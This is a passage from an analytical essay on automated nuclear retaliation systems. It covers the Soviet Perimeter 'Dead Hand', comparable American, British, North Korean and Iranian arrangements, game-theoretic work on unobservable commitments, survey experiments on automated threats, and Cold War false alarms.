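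It is unclear how much protection that gave. The officers would have been sealed underground with no contact with Moscow, and nearly everything they knew about the attack would have come from the same instruments that had triggered the transfer of the decision to them. If the instruments were wrong, the officers had little to check them against. They could still doubt what they saw, or decide that killing millions of people would achieve nothing, which a computer following a fixed rule could not do. That possibility made retaliation slightly less certain from an enemy's point of view.

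### Was it meant to restrain the Kremlin?

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Russian writer on rocketry, said the Soviets built Perimeter to deter themselves, according to a *Wired* magazine passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who gets a doubtful warning of attack may launch at once for fear of losing the chance, but he can wait if he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is dead.

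The reasoning holds up, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a leader thinks a warning is genuine with probability *w*. Launching on a false warning starts a war for nothing, at a cost of *C*. Waiting on a genuine one may forfeit the retaliation, which he values at *R*. If he believes Perimeter would retaliate anyway with probability *r*, launching early gains him only (1 − *r*)*R* when the warning is genuine, so he should launch only if

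*w* > *C*/(*C* + (1 − *r*)*R*).

With *C* and *R* both at 100 and no Perimeter, he launches as soon as the warning seems more likely true than false. If he thinks Perimeter is 90 percent reliable, he has to be about 91 percent sure that the warning is true before he launches. This restraint depends on what he believes about Perimeter, not on what the enemy believes.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, which is a serious defect in a system meant to deter foreigners but fits the claim that it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. The design fits too, since leaders could activate Perimeter on a doubtful warning and wait, and the system would shut down if the warning proved false. But Soviet officials kept most things about nuclear weapons secret whatever their purpose, and the testimony for the claim comes from two men speaking long afterwards. Nobody has produced a case of a Soviet leader who held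 back from launching because of Perimeter. The claim is also compatible with Blair's explanation, because Perimeter could calm a leader in this way only if it really would retaliate after a decapitation strike. Restraint may have been one of several reasons for building it, or a benefit its builders came to appreciate later.

### Perimeter today

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept the system on alert at all times and was spending lavishly on modernising it. In December 2011 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakayev, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in a public quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025. Officials who make such remarks have an obvious interest in making other countries fear the system, and they give no technical detail. The SS-17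 silos of the 1980s are long gone, so the hardware must have changed. Outsiders can only guess whether the system still needs officers to launch the rockets after its sensors detect an attack.

### American and British arrangements

The United States dealt with the same danger mainly through pre-delegation, giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Declassified papers show that President Eisenhower approved such instructions in the late 1950s. Blair says that variants of them existed until at least the mid-1980s, and he presumed in 1993 that they were still in force. He says they applied when commanders had lost contact with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are almost the same conditions as Perimeter's. He describes the American system as having "less technical gadgetry but more distribution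 of launching authority". He adds that the militaries of both countries held all the codes they needed for an all-out strike, although many people believed that only the presidents had them.

Giving more people the authority to retaliate makes the ability to retaliate more likely to survive an attack, but it also lets more people make a mistake. Suppose 20 commanders can each order a strike, and in a severe crisis each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the conditions for a strike have been met. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. These numbers are invented, and real commanders talk to one another, which can correct an error or spread it.

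The Americans also had command rockets. Under the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which the Air Force retired in 1991, a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried radio transmitters. When a crew received an order, they would record it on the transmitter and launch the missile, which would broadcast the order to other nuclear forces as it flew. The hardware closely resembled the last stage of Perimeter, but the American system had no sensors to trigger it. It also broadcast to people, who had to check that the message was genuine before they fired anything, whereas Perimeter's rockets sent their orders directly to the missiles. Some American strategists have since called for an American dead hand.

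A British prime minister writes the letters of last resort in peacetime, without having to interpret a warning or decide within minutes, so the decision comes earlier than in any of the other arrangements here. Because the letters may order the recipients to hold fire, this is also the only one of these arrangements in which nobody but the prime minister knows whether there is a threat of retaliation.

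| Arrangement | Isolation | Indifference | Irrevocability | Continuity | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Once the link to the General Staff is dead | Does not arise for the sensors, depends on the crew | Once the command rockets fly | Yes | Some: protected bunker, unlock codes |
| US pre-delegation | Only when commanders are out of contact | Depends on the commander | Not before launch | Yes, if one authorised commander survives | Some |
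| US command rockets | In flight | Does not arise | The broadcast, but not always the forces that hear it | Carries an order but cannot originate one | Uncertain |
| British letters | Only when the submarine is out of contact | Depends on the captain | Not before launch | Yes | Some |

Perimeter scores higher than the others on irrevocability because it removes the missile crews, the last people who could have hesitated. But while the General Staff is alive and connected, Perimeter's owners keep more control than the word "doomsday" suggests. They decide whether to activate it, and the launch decision does not pass to the bunker as long as they stay on the line. Its weakness is that a dead line looks the same whether the people at the other end have been killed or have only lost their connection.

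### What North Korean law provides

In May 2026 many news outlets reported that North Korea's constitution now orders an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy kills Kim Jong Un. Fox News quoted an "updated provision" under which a strike follows "automatically and immediately" if hostile forces endanger the command system. Bulin's article was headlined *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*.

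The quoted words come from Article 3 of an older text, the law on nuclear forces policy that North Korea's parliament adopted on 8 September 2022. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) quoted them the following month, together with a clause under which the strike would follow an "operation plan" decided in advance. We Are The Mighty's *North Korea will automatically launch its nuclear arsenal* made much the same claim about Kim's death that autumn, three and a half years before it became news again.

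Article 89 of the constitution gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, an office Kim holds, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). The chairman "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The translated article does not contain the word "automatically". The institute's commentary says at one point that the chairman "should" delegate, but its translation says "may", and *Quick Take*, from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, also interprets the article as giving Kim an option.

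The reports show this mix-up. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* correctly attributes the sentence to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, but then quotes the historian Andrei Lankov saying the policy has been "enshrined in the constitution". Bulin's article has a headline about an automatic strike but cites Article 89, which permits delegation. South Korea's intelligence service briefed lawmakers on the amendments that week, and the summary in Asia Business Daily's *NIS* mentions authority over nuclear weapons but no automatic launch. Lankov calls the killing of Iran's leaders a "wake-up call" for Pyongyang, which may explain why North Korea gave the subject more prominence in 2026, but not the wording, which dates from 2022.

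The meaning of "automatically" in the 2022 law is harder to settle. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by the South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu, argues that reading delegation into the clause would be excessive, and that it probably refers to something like Perimeter. Lee thinks North Korea will try to build such a system in the long term, and notes that the country's early-warning system is weak. According to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the analyst Ankit Panda thought the wording might instead mean that a designated senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were dead. 38 North likewise thinks that delegation has probably been part of North Korean planning for years, and that Article 89 mostly publicises it. The Institute for the Study of War, by contrast, treats Article 89 as North Korea's first mention of delegation.

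The trigger in the law supports the reading that people, not a computer, would carry out the retaliation. The clause applies when an attack places the command system "in danger", which somebody has to judge because no sensor measures it. Officers who carry out a prepared plan without waiting for another order would fit the word "automatically" as well as a computer would. The trigger is also much broader than Perimeter's. It requires neither a nuclear explosion nor the death of the leadership, so a conventional raid on a headquarters could meet it.

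Article 89 gives Kim a reason to prepare a successor command but does not require him to use it. The Institute for the Study of War points out that his increasingly dispersed and mobile forces could be cut off from the centre in a war, which makes delegation more useful, while his wish for absolute control discourages it. Of the five properties of unresponsiveness, both texts provide only for continuity. An enemy cannot reliably tell from them whether anyone could call off a strike begun by mistake.

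### Iran after the killing of Ali Khamenei

Iran has tried a conventional version of the same idea in war. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls Iran's ballistic missiles. After watching Iraq's centralised army collapse in 2003, the Guards had reorganised under a doctrine known as mosaic defence. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* explains that each of the 31 provinces has its own headquarters and chain of command, so that it can keep fighting if it loses contact with Tehran. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post says the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack. A deputy defence minister said that commanders had named successors three ranks deep.

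On 1 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described the country's units as "independent and somehow isolated" and confirmed that they were following general instructions they had received beforehand, as The Week's *Has Iran’s elite force split up?* (2026) reports. He told Al Jazeera that an attack on the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, was "not our choice". He added that the government had told the armed forces to be careful about their targets.

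Six days later President Masoud Pezeshkian, one of three members of an interim leadership council, apologised to Iran's neighbours and said the forces should stop attacking them unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* quotes him as saying that the forces, left without commanders, had "acted on their own authority". According to Azmi (2026), in *Why did Iran's president apologise?*, he also suggested that they had been working under "fire at will" instructions. Missiles and drones were flying towards Gulf states as he apologised, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reported intercepting missiles that afternoon. In *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026), the Associated Press took this as a sign that the political leadership did not fully command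 the armed forces.

So officials said, in effect, that they had trouble restraining their own units. It is less clear whether they were right, because other leaders wanted the strikes to continue. Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy (2026) report in *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* that the head of the judiciary, who sat on the same council as Pezeshkian, promised that intense attacks on targets in the region would go on. Ali Larijani, a senior security official, insisted that the leaders did not disagree. Pezeshkian retreated from his apology the next day.

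The pattern of the strikes doesn't settle the question either. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* points out that Iran hit four Gulf states within hours, which looks planned, though the plan could have been part of advance instructions. An analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies told RFE/RL that the size of the barrages implied a working command system. Reuters' sources said the Guards were involved in every major decision. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards at an American policy organisation, told Reuters that increasingly wild strikes on civilian targets might mean the command structure was starting to break down, but Reuters added that it was unclear how far those strikes were deliberate. Azmi allows for either a breakdown in communication or resistance from factions that did not want to scale back the war.

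There is therefore good evidence of advance instructions, but not of a complete loss of control. Araghchi and Pezeshkian were both talking to angry neighbours, and it suited them to blame units they could not reach. But Pezeshkian did publicly announce a halt, and the attacks continued. Part of the reason is that the Guards had answered only to Khamenei, so the strike that killed him also removed the one person with undisputed authority to call them off. Planning for forces to keep fighting without their leaders does not ensure that anyone will be able to make peace.

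Mohan's *Mosaic Defence* (2026), a later assessment for an Indian military think tank, reaches a similar view, though largely from secondary sources. Iran kept fighting and avoided the sudden collapse Iraq had suffered, but its coordinated salvos gave way to sporadic launches, and some strikes apparently went further than Iran's leaders intended. Mohan finds no strong public evidence that Iran had ever rehearsed operating all 31 commands while cut off from Tehran.

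Other people could still try to influence Iran's provincial commanders, as they could Perimeter's duty officers. Trump threatened Iranian forces with "certain death" and offered immunity to those who surrendered. A cut-off officer may hear such an offer on the radio and accept it, or hear his own president announce a halt and comply. An automatic launcher following the same advance instructions would not respond to either message unless its builders had designed it to receive the message and stop.

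## Whether adversaries believe an automated threat

A launcher that nobody can call off deters an enemy only if the enemy believes that it exists, that it is switched on, and that its owner has not kept a hidden override. Kahn's driver convinces his opponent by throwing his steering wheel out of the car in plain view. A government with a computer in a bunker has no comparably visible way to show that it has given up control.

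An automated threat can deter an enemy who only partly believes it. Suppose state B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that state A has built the device, an 80 percent chance that A has switched it on if it has built it, and a 25 percent chance that a working device has no override. If A's leaders would use any override they had, B should expect retaliation with a probability of 10 percent. That is above B's threshold of about 5 percent, so B is deterred. The same probability would not deter a government with a threshold of 34 percent, such as one that expected to fall unless it attacked.

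B can improve on guessing at these percentages by asking what A would choose to do if nobody could check. Economists have studied this question in detail.

### Contracts that rivals cannot read

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, considers a principal, such as a company owner, who hires an agent to compete on his behalf. If the owner's contract rewards his manager for starting a price war whenever a rival enters the market, rivals who can read the contract may stay out. If they can't read it, the owner would do better to reward the manager for making profits. Rivals can work this out, so they have no reason to fear a price war. Katz argues that an unobservable contract fails as a commitment when it is common knowledge that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing an agent and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

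A retaliation machine seems to fit this case well, since it needs no pay or rest and runs whatever program its owner installs. But Katz also finds an exception that matters for weapons. Agents are usually hard to manage, and terms that the owner includes only to manage the agent can commit it as a side effect. Rivals can believe such terms because the owner has his own reason to include them.

An adversary is more likely to believe that a state has automated a weapon if the state would want the automation even if no enemy knew about it. An enemy can believe, without inspecting a ship's Phalanx gun, that the crew might set it to fire without approval, because a crew that waited for approval could lose the ship. A state whose leaders are exposed to a sudden strike has a similarly believable motive for a dead-hand system. It is much harder to see why a state would automate an offensive threat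 while its leaders were safe and in contact with their forces, except to impress the enemy.

### When the enemy sees imperfectly

Intelligence services usually see some of what an adversary does, though they sometimes get it wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first player loses the advantage of moving first if the second player observes that move with even a slight chance of error.

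The reasoning is easier to follow with a retaliation machine. Suppose A can seal its machine so that nobody can stop it, or secretly keep an override. Sealing it costs A 1, because it makes an accident more likely. With the same invented losses as before, and A's result first:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A seals the machine | −1, 0 | −151, −200 |
| A keeps an override | 0, 0 | −100, +10 |

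Whatever B does, A is better off with an override, so A would seal the machine only to influence B. If B could see the machine perfectly, sealing it would be worthwhile, because A would lose 1 instead of 100.

Suppose that B's spies report the wrong answer 1 percent of the time. If B is convinced that A has sealed the machine, it will dismiss any report of an override as a rare mistake and hold back. A then gains 1 by keeping an override, because B still doesn't attack. B can foresee this, so it cannot remain convinced. The only stable outcome in which each side makes one definite choice is that A keeps the override and B attacks.

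In the game of chicken, a driver who is confident that his opponent will yield wants to drive straight on whether or not anyone is watching, so a little noise in what the opponent sees need not spoil his plan. A retaliation machine is more vulnerable to such noise because its owner wants it sealed only for its effect on the adversary.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with particular probabilities. In one such equilibrium of the example, A seals the machine about 83 percent of the time, and B attacks about 1 percent of the time when its spies report an override. B has a reason to take these reports seriously because A may really have kept an override. That small chance of an attack is enough to make cheating no better for A than sealing the machine.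 A's expected loss is about 1.02, only slightly more than if B saw everything. Van Damme and Hurkens also combined two existing theories of how players settle on one equilibrium among several, and found that the combined theory selects this one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reached a similar conclusion for larger games: at least one of the outcomes that perfect observation would produce almost always survives a little noise.

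A real B would also be unsure what A's leaders want. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi 1999) adds this kind of private information to Bagwell's model. Leaders who wanted revenge might seal the machine even if nobody could see them do it, so B cannot rule out that they have.

Spying on an automated system may also cost money. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first player's move undermines commitment as much as hiding the move completely. An enemy who is sure what its spies would find has no reason to pay them, and without them the system's owner can cheat. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds an equilibrium that fully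 preserves this value when the second player can choose how precise an observation to pay for.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute on 120 economics students in Berlin. One student in each pair committed to a move by writing it on a sticker and hiding it in an envelope, then drew a numbered chip from an urn to determine whether the signal written on the outside would be true. With 1 percent noise, 13 of the 20 first movers chose the commitment in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's prediction looked plausible in the first round of the noisier game, but the students moved away from it as they gained experience. In the published version, Huck and Müller likewise found no support for his prediction among experienced players.

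The students had advantages that nuclear powers lack. They played several rounds and learned after each one how their opponents had responded. The experimenters also fixed the error rate and told everyone what it was. In the example of A and B, the favourable equilibrium disappears if B's spies are wrong more than about 40 percent of the time. Reports about a hidden override in someone else's software could easily be wrong that often.

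### Software and the hidden override

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation is in software, which makes its effects hard to demonstrate before a crisis. In their comparison, a state that automates retaliation but cannot prove it is like a driver who tears out the steering wheel and then can't throw it out of the window. The state has lost flexibility without making its threat more credible, and the crisis is more dangerous than before.

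The owner could invite inspectors to read the program, but the source code would only show them what the machine would do if it ran that code. They would also have to establish that the computers in the bunker were running it and would keep running it after the inspection, when technicians could install a different version the same evening. An override could also exist outside the program, as a switch on the power supply, a way of jamming the order on its way to the missiles, or an officer with instructions to cut a cable. Inspectors may therefore find an override, but they can't prove that none exists.

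Thorough inspection would also weaken the machine as a weapon. An enemy who knew the exact sensor thresholds could try to stay below them, and one who had the code could search it for flaws. The owner therefore has to weigh the credibility gained by disclosure against the risk of tampering. Governments threatening each other with nuclear weapons are unlikely to allow such inspection, although a program is in principle easier to examine than a leader's mind. Two governments that wanted to reassure each other could perhaps design hardware that both could check.

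A government with an automated nuclear system has a strong reason to keep an override, since it protects against a false alarm and doesn't weaken deterrence as long as the enemy doesn't suspect it exists. But the enemy can suspect an override without any evidence, and the more responsible the government seems, the harder it is to believe that it has left itself no way to stop a launch.

How much a suspected override weakens the threat depends on who would be left to use it. After a successful decapitation strike, the people who knew about the override might be dead, so a dead-hand system can remain frightening even if everyone assumes it has one. In a dispute over a border or an ally, the leaders are alive and in contact, and the enemy can expect them to stop the launch. Automation therefore adds least credibility to threats made in these disputes, which are already the hardest to believe.

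Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by testing or demonstrating the system, telling the other government privately, or announcing it publicly so that backing down would be embarrassing at home. These steps might persuade an enemy that the machine exists, but they give little evidence of whether humans can override it. Even the full rehearsal of Perimeter in 1984 looked like a routine test to American intelligence. A state could also stay deliberately vague. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even an uncertain claim can make a threat more credible, provided the enemy gives it some probability above zero. This is true, but the probability still has to reach the enemy's threshold.

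### Why Moscow kept Perimeter secret

Perimeter's secrecy is odd if deterrence depends on the enemy knowing about the device. Horowitz and colleagues repeat the explanation that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. On this view, Perimeter met the condition of observability because those leaders could know what they had built. It would also have preserved the ability to retaliate after a strike on Moscow, regardless of what anyone believed about it.

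Because of Soviet secrecy, accounts of the dead-hand system conflict. Horowitz and colleagues cite interviews from 1990 and 1993 in which two former Soviet officials, Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov, said that the country had looked into such a system and possibly developed one, but had never put it into operation. They may have meant the fully automatic version that planners rejected. Other insiders confirmed that a system was active but were unclear about how automatic it was. Insiders disagreed even when they were free to talk, so American analysts in 1985 had little chance of working out what would happen if a strike killed the Soviet leadership.

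That uncertainty could have been dangerous, because an American planner who knew nothing of Perimeter might have overestimated what a decapitation strike could achieve. Horowitz and colleagues use the case to warn that governments view automation so differently that one may misjudge the risks another is willing to take.

### Testing automated threats in a survey

No government has openly used an automated nuclear launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz had no real cases to study and ran three survey experiments in Britain instead. Respondents read that it was 2030, that the war in Ukraine had formally ended in 2025, and that Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike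 aircraft against his forces.

In the human-controlled version of the first study, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it instead, and artificial intelligence would launch a weapon as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and in the automated one they had also confirmed that the system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

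For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. They kept this softer wording in the third study, for which the polling company YouGov recruited members of Parliament. Only 117 MPs took part, so each read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 |
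|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a nuclear accident | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. However, between 42 and 47 percent still supported military action. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann have argued that nuclear blackmail fails because nobody believes a state would use nuclear weapons for conquest. These results suggest that automation could weaken their argument without refuting it.

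The second study's text no longer said that the computer had the last word, a change that bears on the problem of the hidden override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the wording mattered, because the two studies used different samples and the effect in the second was in the same direction as in the first, but measured less precisely. An experiment that told a random subset of respondents about an override would be a much better test.

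*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, also includes a scenario in which Putin warned NATO against acting but did not mention nuclear weapons. After this vague warning, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent on average. An explicit threat under human control raised that to 38.5 percent, and an automated one raised it only slightly more, to 39.1 percent. For MPs, nearly all the gain in credibility came from making the threat explicit, which requires no new technology.

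### Why MPs backed down without believing the threat more

The MPs thought an automated threat no more likely to be carried out than a non-automated one, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The first is that MPs may have made the same best guess about both threats but felt less sure of it in the automated case, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it makes sense to avoid even an uncertain chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. The second is that MPs may have thought they could explain a retreat to voters more easily by blaming an unprecedented machine.

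The first explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, as many people do, or to imagine a worse war. If the chance of a nuclear strike is 39 percent either way, the expected loss is the same however unsure anyone feels about the figure. But the survey question covered the use of at least one nuclear weapon, and an MP might think that a computer would be less likely than Putin to stop at one. The second explanation fits the public's greater reluctance to defy the automated threat in the first study, which would make it easier for politicians to justify not defying it. Neither explanation has been tested, since the surveys did not measure how confident MPs were or what they would tell their voters. The result could also be due to chance, since nine percent of 117 is about ten people and this was one of several results examined in the study.

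The findings on accidents also cast doubt on Schwartz and Horowitz's suggestion that fear of an accident might help the threatener, because the target may back down to avoid one. A target gains from backing down only if that makes it safer, and automation did not increase this gain. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by more than 13 points if it did not. Among MPs, giving in would have lowered the average perceived risk by 12.2 points under human control (38.5 minus 26.3) and by 10.9 points under automation (39.1 minus 28.2).

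Fear of accidents helps Russia only if NATO expects it to switch the system off once NATO gives in. The scenario included no such promise. Respondents in the first study may have backed away because the whole situation seemed more dangerous, without comparing the risk of an accident if NATO gave in with the risk if it did not. A government's advisers would be more likely to make that comparison, and might conclude that the government should act quickly against the system because it is prone to accidents.

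Schwartz and Horowitz expected an automated threat to harm Russia in the long term too, by increasing British support for military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament. In the first study, it did not significantly change either kind of support. They think respondents already felt so threatened by any explicit nuclear threat that automating it made little difference.

### What the experiments leave out

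Respondents read that their own and allied intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine was switched on, so they did not have to decide whether it was real. In the first study, they also read that the computer would have the final say. The experiments therefore measure what people do once they believe in an automated threat, and provide almost no evidence about how a government would come to believe in one. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this and leave the effect of uncertainty to later research. This is probably the most important gap, because intelligence agencies could not confirm whether a hidden override existed.

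A survey also differs from a real crisis. An MP filling in a questionnaire has no officials to consult or allies to persuade, and faces no consequences for a wrong answer. Most MPs are not nuclear experts, and few would take part in the actual decision. Schwartz and Horowitz note other features of the scenario that could push the results either way. Britain has a treaty obligation to defend Estonia and has its own nuclear weapons, which should stiffen resistance, and Russia has made nuclear threats over Ukraine that it did not carry out. On the other hand, Russia has operated a partly automated system before and has shown in Ukraine that it will accept enormous losses.

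Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) overstate the result in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a general audience. They write, without separating MPs from the public, that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but only the first study found both effects. Their more cautious claim in the journal, that each study gave at least some evidence of an advantage, is accurate.

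If that advantage is real, a state can try to get it by lying. A leader who announces an automatic launch system without building one avoids the expense and the risk of an accident, and if the enemy believes him, he gains as much as a leader who built one. The enemy knows this and should discount any announcement made without proof. A state that really has automated its threat may therefore be taken for a bluffer. This is the worst case for everyone, because the enemy then crosses the line and triggers the launch.

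Promises of human control are just as hard to check. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, while Russia has not. Any of the four would have to repudiate its promise before it could make an automated threat. Russia can leave other governments unsure whether humans control its weapons without breaking a promise.

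### Medvedev, Trump and the submarines

Russia's ambiguity briefly became news in the summer of 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was trading insults with Donald Trump over Trump's ultimatums about Ukraine. On 31 July Medvedev advised Trump on Telegram to remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's remarks were more than words. He did not say whether he meant nuclear-armed submarines or only nuclear-powered ones. The Kremlin played the matter down, and its spokesman said American submarines were always on duty anyway.

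The exchange is weak evidence about automated threats. Medvedev did not say that Perimeter was switched on, name an action that would trigger it or claim that nobody could stop it. His post was a taunt from an official with no known authority to order a launch. Trump did not visibly back down, but Medvedev had made no specific demand, and Trump might have answered any other nuclear taunt in the same way. We cannot tell from his reply whether he thought Perimeter was automatic, or even considered the question. The reply was also as hard to verify as Medvedev's hint, because the United States keeps the positions of its submarines secret.

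## False alarms and opposing automatic commitments

A state that convinces its enemy that nobody can stop its automatic retaliation system won't be able to stop it during a false alarm either. The system can start a war without malfunctioning, because it launches when sensor readings meet the condition its builders set, even if nobody has attacked. Two such systems can also destroy both states while working as designed, if each state has committed to punish what the other has committed to do.

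### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must be usable whenever legitimate leaders order their use, or an enemy may gamble on a first strike. They must also never go off by accident or without authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Feaver (2017) told the US Senate, in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that measures which help meet one requirement can compromise the other. For example, pre-delegation, which authorizes commanders in advance to use the weapons, strengthens "always" but weakens "never".

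Taking people out of the launch sequence is an extreme case of favouring "always". Suppose a duty officer would refuse 5 percent of valid orders but catch 80 percent of false ones. Replacing the officer with a relay raises the chance of retaliation from 95 to 100 percent and makes false launches five times as common. A 5 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an enemy like state B, so the increase adds almost nothing to deterrence. The relay would help deter B only if B thought that officers would nearly always refuse.

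A fully automatic launch system has been technically possible for decades, but Feaver says every generation of strategic leaders has understood that it would be "foolhardy in the extreme". In his view, people introduce risks, but they can also notice that something is wrong.

### How much deterrence a machine has to buy

Suppose a machine has a 0.1 percent chance each year of launching when nobody has attacked. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such false launch is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 percent.

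Whether this is worth accepting depends on how many real attacks the machine prevents. State A loses 100 in an attack it does not answer and 150 in a full nuclear war. Let *a* be the yearly chance of attack without the machine, *b* the chance with it, and *f* the chance of a false launch. The machine reduces A's expected loss when

100*a* > 150(*b* + *f*).

If the machine lowers the yearly chance of attack from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and *f* is also 0.1 percent, A's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.3 a year, so A should build it. But if A's submarines and living leaders already keep that chance at 0.1 percent, even a machine that deterred every attack would raise the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.15. The case for building the machine depends on how much it adds to the deterrent A already has, which may be very little for a state with a secure second-strike force.

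A also has no good way to measure *f*. Engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a false launch to be 95 percent confident, from experience alone, that the rate is below 0.1 percent a year. They can simulate attacks instead, but a simulation tests only the situations somebody thought to include. If A switches the machine on only in crises, for ten days a year, the risk over 50 years drops to about 0.14 percent, assuming misleading signals are no more likely in a crisis than at other times. That assumption is doubtful, because in a crisis forces move, radars come under attack and people make mistakes.

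### Three warning failures

The Cold War's false alarms give some idea of the false warnings a machine would have received. A launch-on-warning machine fires when sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed, while a machine like Perimeter waits for signs of nuclear explosions.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. A technician had loaded a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a live computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that the radar stations detected no missiles, and that some people doubted the warning from the start because relations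 with Moscow were fairly calm.

A single component in NORAD's computers caused three false warnings in May and June 1980. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the defence secretary to President Carter, describes them. The first lasted six seconds, and the second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. Programmers changed the software to recognise a repeat, but it did not immediately identify a similar error three days later. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, judged in 1981 that further changes should prevent such alerts, but later testimony in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* acknowledged that false events had not stopped.

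The Soviet case is better known. On 26 September 1983 the Oko satellite system reported several American Minuteman missiles in flight (UPI, 2019). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was an error and reported it as one. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. This may overstate his power, since he could pass a warning up the chain but could not order a launch. His superiors might also have doubted the warning, whereas a launch-on-warning machine would have had no superiors to question it.

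| Failure | Machine that fires on the first warning | Machine that needs satellites and radar to agree | Machine that waits for detonations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tape, 1979 | Fires | Holds, since radars saw nothing | Holds |
| Faulty component, 1980 | Fires, if it relies on NORAD's messages | Probably holds | Holds |
| Satellite error, 1983 | Fires | Probably holds | Holds |

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree removes much of the danger from false alarms, but radars also make mistakes. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference, according to the National Security Archive.

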